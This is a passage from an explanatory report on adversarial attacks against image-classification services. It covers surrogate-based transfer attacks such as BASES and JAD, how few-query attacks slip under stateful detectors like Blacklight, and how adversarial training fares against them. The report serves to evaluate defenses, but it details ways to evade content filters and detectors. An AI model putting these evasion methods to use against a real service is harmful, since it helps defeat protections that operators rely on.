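The test should also give the attacker the freedom a real one would have, including tuned settings and several attempts. DazzlePatch's success rate against QPA rose from 34.5% after one run to 54.5% after five. The query limit should be many times what the attack needs without a defense, since otherwise a modest slowdown looks like complete protection. Success rates at several query limits, and at several limits on the change to the image, are more useful than a single figure. Testing more images also narrows the range of plausible success rates. Zero successes on 200 images rule out a true rate above about 1.5%, compared with about 14% for 20 images.

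A test of a detector should define a successful attack according to how the service responds to flagged queries. Liu and colleagues counted any run that Blacklight flagged as a failure, so nearly all the rival attacks they tried failed on every image. That rule makes sense if the service bans flagged accounts and the attacker has only one. But Blacklight rejects the query and doesn't ban the account, so the attacker can continue. A fair test lets the attacker continue and reports the total number of queries, the number flagged and the number of accounts used.

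Finally, tests should run the same detector, with the same settings, on ordinary traffic that contains near-copies, such as video in its original order, product photographs and medical images. They should report the false positive rate as the share of ordinary queries flagged, so that readers can compare detectors. Had AdvQDet's tests included such traffic, the shark pictures would have revealed the false positives that came with its 0% before anyone relied on that figure.

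## What of attacks that need few queries or none?

Defenses that make attackers send more queries do little against a transfer attack, which needs only one. The attacker downloads or trains a surrogate model for the same task, computes an adversarial example on it offline, and sends that image to the real service. This often works because models for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries. Researchers call it a zero-query attack because the attacker learns nothing from the service before sending the image.

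Defenses that raise query costs can do almost nothing against attacks that submit only one image. A stateful detector has no earlier queries to compare with the image, and there is no search for noisy answers to disrupt. At $1.50 per thousand queries, one query costs 0.15 cents. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their detector cannot, by definition, detect these attacks. They also pointed out that an attacker who would accept any misclassified image needs no adversarial example. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was 92% accurate, so someone submitting unaltered photographs could expect the first error after about 13 images.

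### How prior knowledge shortens the search

Nelson and colleagues asked in 2010 how an attacker could best use an estimated classifier. Their attacker knows the training algorithm and has examples similar to the defender's training data, so it can train a surrogate and compute the surrogate's minimal adversarial cost offline. If that cost is probably close to the real one, the attacker can start the search with it as the lower bound, which is usually harder to find than the upper bound.

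Better bounds alone save the attacker relatively few queries. For the spam filter with 1,000 features and a convex blocked class, a surrogate might narrow the initial bounds from a factor of 1,000 apart to a factor of two. At a precision of 1%, each line search would then take seven steps instead of ten, and the simple search would take 14,000 queries instead of 20,000.

The surrogate helps far more by suggesting a direction. The simple search needs many queries because it tries 2,000 directions. An attacker who trusts the surrogate's direction can search along it in about ten queries, or skip the search and send an input well past the expected boundary. The attacker loses the guarantee that no smaller change would work, but few attackers need it. A defense that makes every search ten times longer would add 180,000 queries to the full search but only 90 to the search in one direction.

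### Starting from a surrogate's best guess

If the finished image doesn't fool the service, the attacker can still use it as the starting point for a query attack. Suya, Chi and colleagues tested this in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) with score-based attacks, including NES and AutoZOOM, which both estimate gradients. The table shows the average number of queries per adversarial example. The attacks were targeted on ordinary networks and untargeted on the adversarially trained network.

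| Network under attack | Surrogates | Attack | Fooled at the first try | Queries, starting from the original | Queries, starting from the surrogate's image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | Ordinary | AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 1,203 | 276 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | Ordinary | NES | 3.4% | 18,797 | 14,430 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | Ordinary | AutoZOOM | 10.1% | 2,632 | 2,532 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | AutoZOOM | 40.7% | 2,632 | About 2,090 |

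On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, most of the saving in queries came from images that fooled it on the first try. Starting the remaining searches from the failed images instead of the originals also cut their average from 2,143 queries to 781.

The ImageNet attacks still took thousands of queries, but an attacker who doesn't mind which image succeeds could use far fewer. At a success rate of 3.4%, about one image in 29 works on the first try, so the service would receive only about 29 unrelated photographs.

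Suya and colleagues found that a surrogate's gradient was almost perpendicular to the target's, so they had no evidence that it could steer the search itself. Later work has been more successful. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) used surrogates to improve the search directions of hard-label attacks, and two surrogates worked better than one. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes other attacks that learn from surrogates what successful changes look like, then use queries to adjust only part of what they learned.

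*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) introduced BASES, an attack that needs only a few queries. It gives a weight to each of 20 public ImageNet models, computes offline a change that fools the weighted group, and sends the altered image to the service. If that fails, it raises and lowers one model's weight, computes a new image for each setting, and keeps the one whose scores come closer to the goal. The attacker searches over 20 weights instead of 150,000 pixel values. Computing the image for each query took about 18 seconds on one graphics card.

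On three standard networks, BASES succeeded on 96 to nearly 100% of images in targeted attacks, averaging 1.8 to 3 queries. Untargeted attacks almost always succeeded, averaging 1.2 queries. Cai and colleagues also tested BASES on Google's image service without knowing its models or full set of labels. BASES changed the top label for 91 of 100 photographs, using 2.9 queries on average. Any new top label counted as a success, even if both the old and new labels were reasonable.

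### Success rates in 2025 and 2026

The most thorough recent comparison of transfer attacks, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), tested more than 100 attacks on 1,000 images similar to ImageNet's, mostly with a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate. A basic attack, which follows the surrogate's gradient in ten small steps, fooled the other standard networks only 7.5 to 36.5% of the time because it exploited peculiarities of the surrogate. Newer attacks avoid this by combining gradients from many altered versions of the image. OPS, the best untargeted attack, also varies the surrogate at random. L2T, the best targeted attack on standard networks, learns which alterations to use at each step.

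*Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also allows the attacker a few queries. Its attack, JAD, trains an image generator on adversarial examples for two surrogate models. One is a convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small patches of the image, and the other is a transformer, which relates distant parts of the image to each other. The generator learns to alter image regions that influence both models' answers.

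The table shows success rates on standard networks when attackers may change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness levels. The query counts are averages and include the query that submits the finished image. The figures come from separate experiments on different networks.

| Attack | Goal | Queries | Success, convolutional networks | Success, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | Untargeted | 1 | 99% | 91–97% |
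| JAD | Untargeted | 1–17 | 98–100% | 95–97% |
| L2T | Targeted | 1 | 79–89% | 42–94% |
| JAD | Targeted | 2–27 | 94% | 47–57% |

Untargeted attacks on ordinary photographs therefore hardly need queries any more. Targeted attacks still often fail on transformers, but they have improved a great deal since 2019, when Suya and colleagues' surrogate-based attack fooled an ImageNet network on the first try 3.4% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the 2019 test allowed slightly smaller changes to the image and always chose the least likely class as the target.

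JAD's query counts should be read with some caution because the paper describes the attack in two conflicting ways. The text describes scoring several candidate images on the real service at each of about 50 steps, which would take far more queries than the table reports. The written-out algorithm is consistent with the reported counts. It uses surrogates for the search and queries the service only to check whether each finished candidate works. In every ImageNet test the median was one query, so at least half of the successes were probably simple transfers.

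Attackers without surrogates usually need more queries, especially if they change only a small part of the image. *STROKE* (2026), an attack that paints short strokes over 1 to 2% of an image, needs up to a few thousand queries to reach high success rates.

### Too few queries to detect

The detector of Chen and colleagues cannot flag anything until it has stored 50 queries, so it misses an attack that takes three queries, or even 27. Some runs take far more queries than average, but an attacker can give up on any image after 50. Cai and colleagues set the same limit for BASES, for reasons unrelated to detection, and still succeeded on at least 96% of images.

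The attacker doesn't need a new account for each image either. Once the store holds thousands of unrelated photographs, a third query about one image has at most two near-copies among its 50 nearest neighbors. Even if both were identical to it, the mean distance to those 50 neighbors would fall by only about 4%. A thousand targeted attacks at three queries each would cost $4.50 and might need only one account.

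Blacklight needs only one match, so it could catch the second query. But BASES computes a new pattern of changes for each query, and a difference of two or three brightness levels across the whole image is usually enough to avoid a match. Even a detector that blocked every query after the first would fail to stop many attacks, since in a test on VGG-19, BASES achieved its targeted goal at the first query on 54% of images.

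### Combining detection with adversarial training

Chen and colleagues responded by adding a second defense, ensemble adversarial training. It trains the classifier on adversarial examples computed on several other networks, so that examples made on an attacker's surrogate are less likely to fool it.

They tested the combination on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 0.05. To favor the attacker, they trained the surrogate on the same images as the defended classifier. FGSM takes one large step along the surrogate's gradient, while the Carlini–Wagner attack uses many small steps to search for a change.

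| Measure | Ordinary classifier | With ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on unaltered images | 7.8% | 14.6% |
| Transfer success, FGSM, untargeted | 73.8% | 14.4% |
| Transfer success, Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | 59.1% | 16.4% |
| Transfer success, Carlini–Wagner, targeted | 18.8% | 1.0% |

The untargeted rates in the last column are close to the classifier's error rate on unaltered images. If Chen and colleagues counted images the classifier already got wrong, the attacks caused almost no additional errors. But this protection also gives ordinary users about 68,000 more wrong answers per million images.

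Adversarial training alone does not stop an attacker who can query the classifier. Boundary Attack still succeeded on 95% of images, because it searches for this classifier's own boundary instead of guessing it from another model, but it set off the detector 391 times on average. The two defenses therefore cover different attackers, since training makes the guess less likely to be right and detection makes it harder to search unnoticed.

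The transfer attacks in this test are now old, and stronger ones weaken the first half of the combination. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) used four surrogates at once and fooled two networks defended by ensemble adversarial training 28% and 42% of the time, compared with about 78% for standard convolutional networks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the OPS attack succeeded 61% of the time against an adversarially trained network. The weakest attacks still scored about 40%, probably because the network misclassified that many images without any attack. Such errors rarely count as successes in targeted attacks, where L2T succeeded 0.2% of the time and OPS 45% against the same network.

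Attackers can also use adversarially trained surrogates. In Suya and colleagues' tests, this raised first-try success against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 10.1% to 40.7%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that related defenses share weaknesses, so an attack on one exposes them all.

A service might therefore keep its defense secret. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found that attacks on undefended CIFAR-10 models reduced accuracy by 49 percentage points more when made with undefended surrogates than with the best defended ones. Against defended models, defended surrogates reduced accuracy by at least 4.6 points more than undefended ones. Secrecy makes a single attempt less likely to succeed, but an attacker can use two queries to send one image made with each kind of surrogate.

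### Where surrogates are poor

Attackers can find many surrogate models for everyday photographs. Cai and colleagues could choose from 56 ImageNet models in one public collection, but acknowledged that other tasks may not offer enough variety. Success also depends on which surrogates attackers use. Only one of Cai and colleagues' 20 surrogates was a transformer. When they attacked a large transformer that returned only labels, targeted success started at 18% and reached 63% after more queries. With the older network VGG-16 as the only surrogate, *Everywhere Attack* (2025) raised the average success rate of a basic targeted attack from 0.2% to 10.2%, far below the best rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

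Transfer is even harder when the surrogate and the target learned from different data. If a factory trains a classifier on private images of its own parts, an outsider may find no suitable model to download. The attacker can train one on the service's answers, but that requires queries. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this attack that sent widely spaced variants of one image and trained a small surrogate on the answers. It used 8,192 queries and set off the detector 82 times, but untargeted attacks succeeded on only 14% of images and the targeted version failed.

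Secret features cause attackers similar difficulties in spam and malware detection. An attacker who doesn't know which features a filter uses cannot be sure that a surrogate uses the same ones. Even if it does, an attack on the surrogate produces only a list of feature values, and the attacker may need queries to find out whether an actual email or program matches them closely enough.

High success rates for untargeted attacks on ImageNet may exaggerate the danger to a content filter. An untargeted attack on a classifier with 1,000 classes succeeds if it makes the classifier mistake one breed of dog for another, but an attacker facing a filter with two classes has to move a forbidden image all the way into the allowed class.

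In all these cases, an attacker whose first guess fails has to search, often with hundreds or thousands of queries, and the service can then use limits, noise and detection to make the search harder. These defenses work only while the model remains secret, because an attacker who obtains a copy can do the whole search offline, as Chen and colleagues point out.
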